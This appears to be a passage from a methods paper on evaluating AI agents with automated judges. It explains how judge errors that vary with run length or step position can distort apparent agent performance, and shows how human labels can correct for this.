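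Errors that grow with length can make an agent appear to behave differently on long tasks. In a small example from *iOSWorld*, the judge's only disagreements with people on short, single-app tasks were three runs that it accepted and they rejected. On tasks involving several apps, which took more than twice as many steps on average, the only disagreements were five runs that it rejected and they accepted. The judge agreed with people about equally often on both (88% and 91%), but its errors raised the success rate on short tasks by about 12 points and lowered it on long ones by about 9. Its scores therefore exaggerated the agent's decline on longer tasks by about 20 points, though with only eight disagreements, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

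The same can happen within a run. Let $p_t$ be the true share of bad steps at position $t$, $r_t$ the share of bad steps that the judge catches and $f_t$ the share of good steps that it wrongly flags. The share of steps that it flags is then

$$q_t = p_t\,r_t + (1 - p_t)\,f_t$$

Suppose that 10% of an agent's steps are bad throughout a run and that the judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps. If the judge catches 80% of bad steps early in the run but only 50% late in the run, the share of all steps it flags falls by almost a third, from 9.8% to 6.8%. The agent seems to improve, although its behaviour hasn't changed. If the judge instead catches 80% of bad steps throughout but wrongly flags 10% of good steps late in the run, the share it flags rises from 9.8% to 17%, and the agent seems to get much worse.

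Human labels on a sample of early and late steps would make it possible to correct for this. They provide estimates of $r_t$ and $f_t$, and rearranging the formula gives

$$p_t = \frac{q_t - f_t}{r_t - f_t}$$

In the first example, the late steps give (0.068 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02) = 10%, the correct value. Fan and colleagues compared long runs with other runs, not late steps with early ones, so their results can't provide these estimates.

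Under an error-propagation rule, even perfect labels can make an agent falsely appear to get worse over a run. If an agent has a 5% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers, 5% of first steps, 40% of tenth steps and 64% of twentieth steps are wrong. The agent is no more likely to make a new mistake at step 20 than at step 1. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent becomes less careful over time should count new mistakes instead of all wrong steps.

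Labels for an agent's purpose raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues calculate how often each action occurs in the early, middle and late parts of a run. Their labelling model is given only the eight preceding steps each time, which should stop its errors from growing just because the run gets longer. It could still make different errors late in a run if agents write differently there. Gao and colleagues' finding that agents reflect more near the end of failed runs also depends on a model's labels. In Zhao and colleagues' check, the person and the model never agreed on an instance of reflection. Gao and colleagues used different models, but people should still label some early and late turns before anyone relies on their finding.
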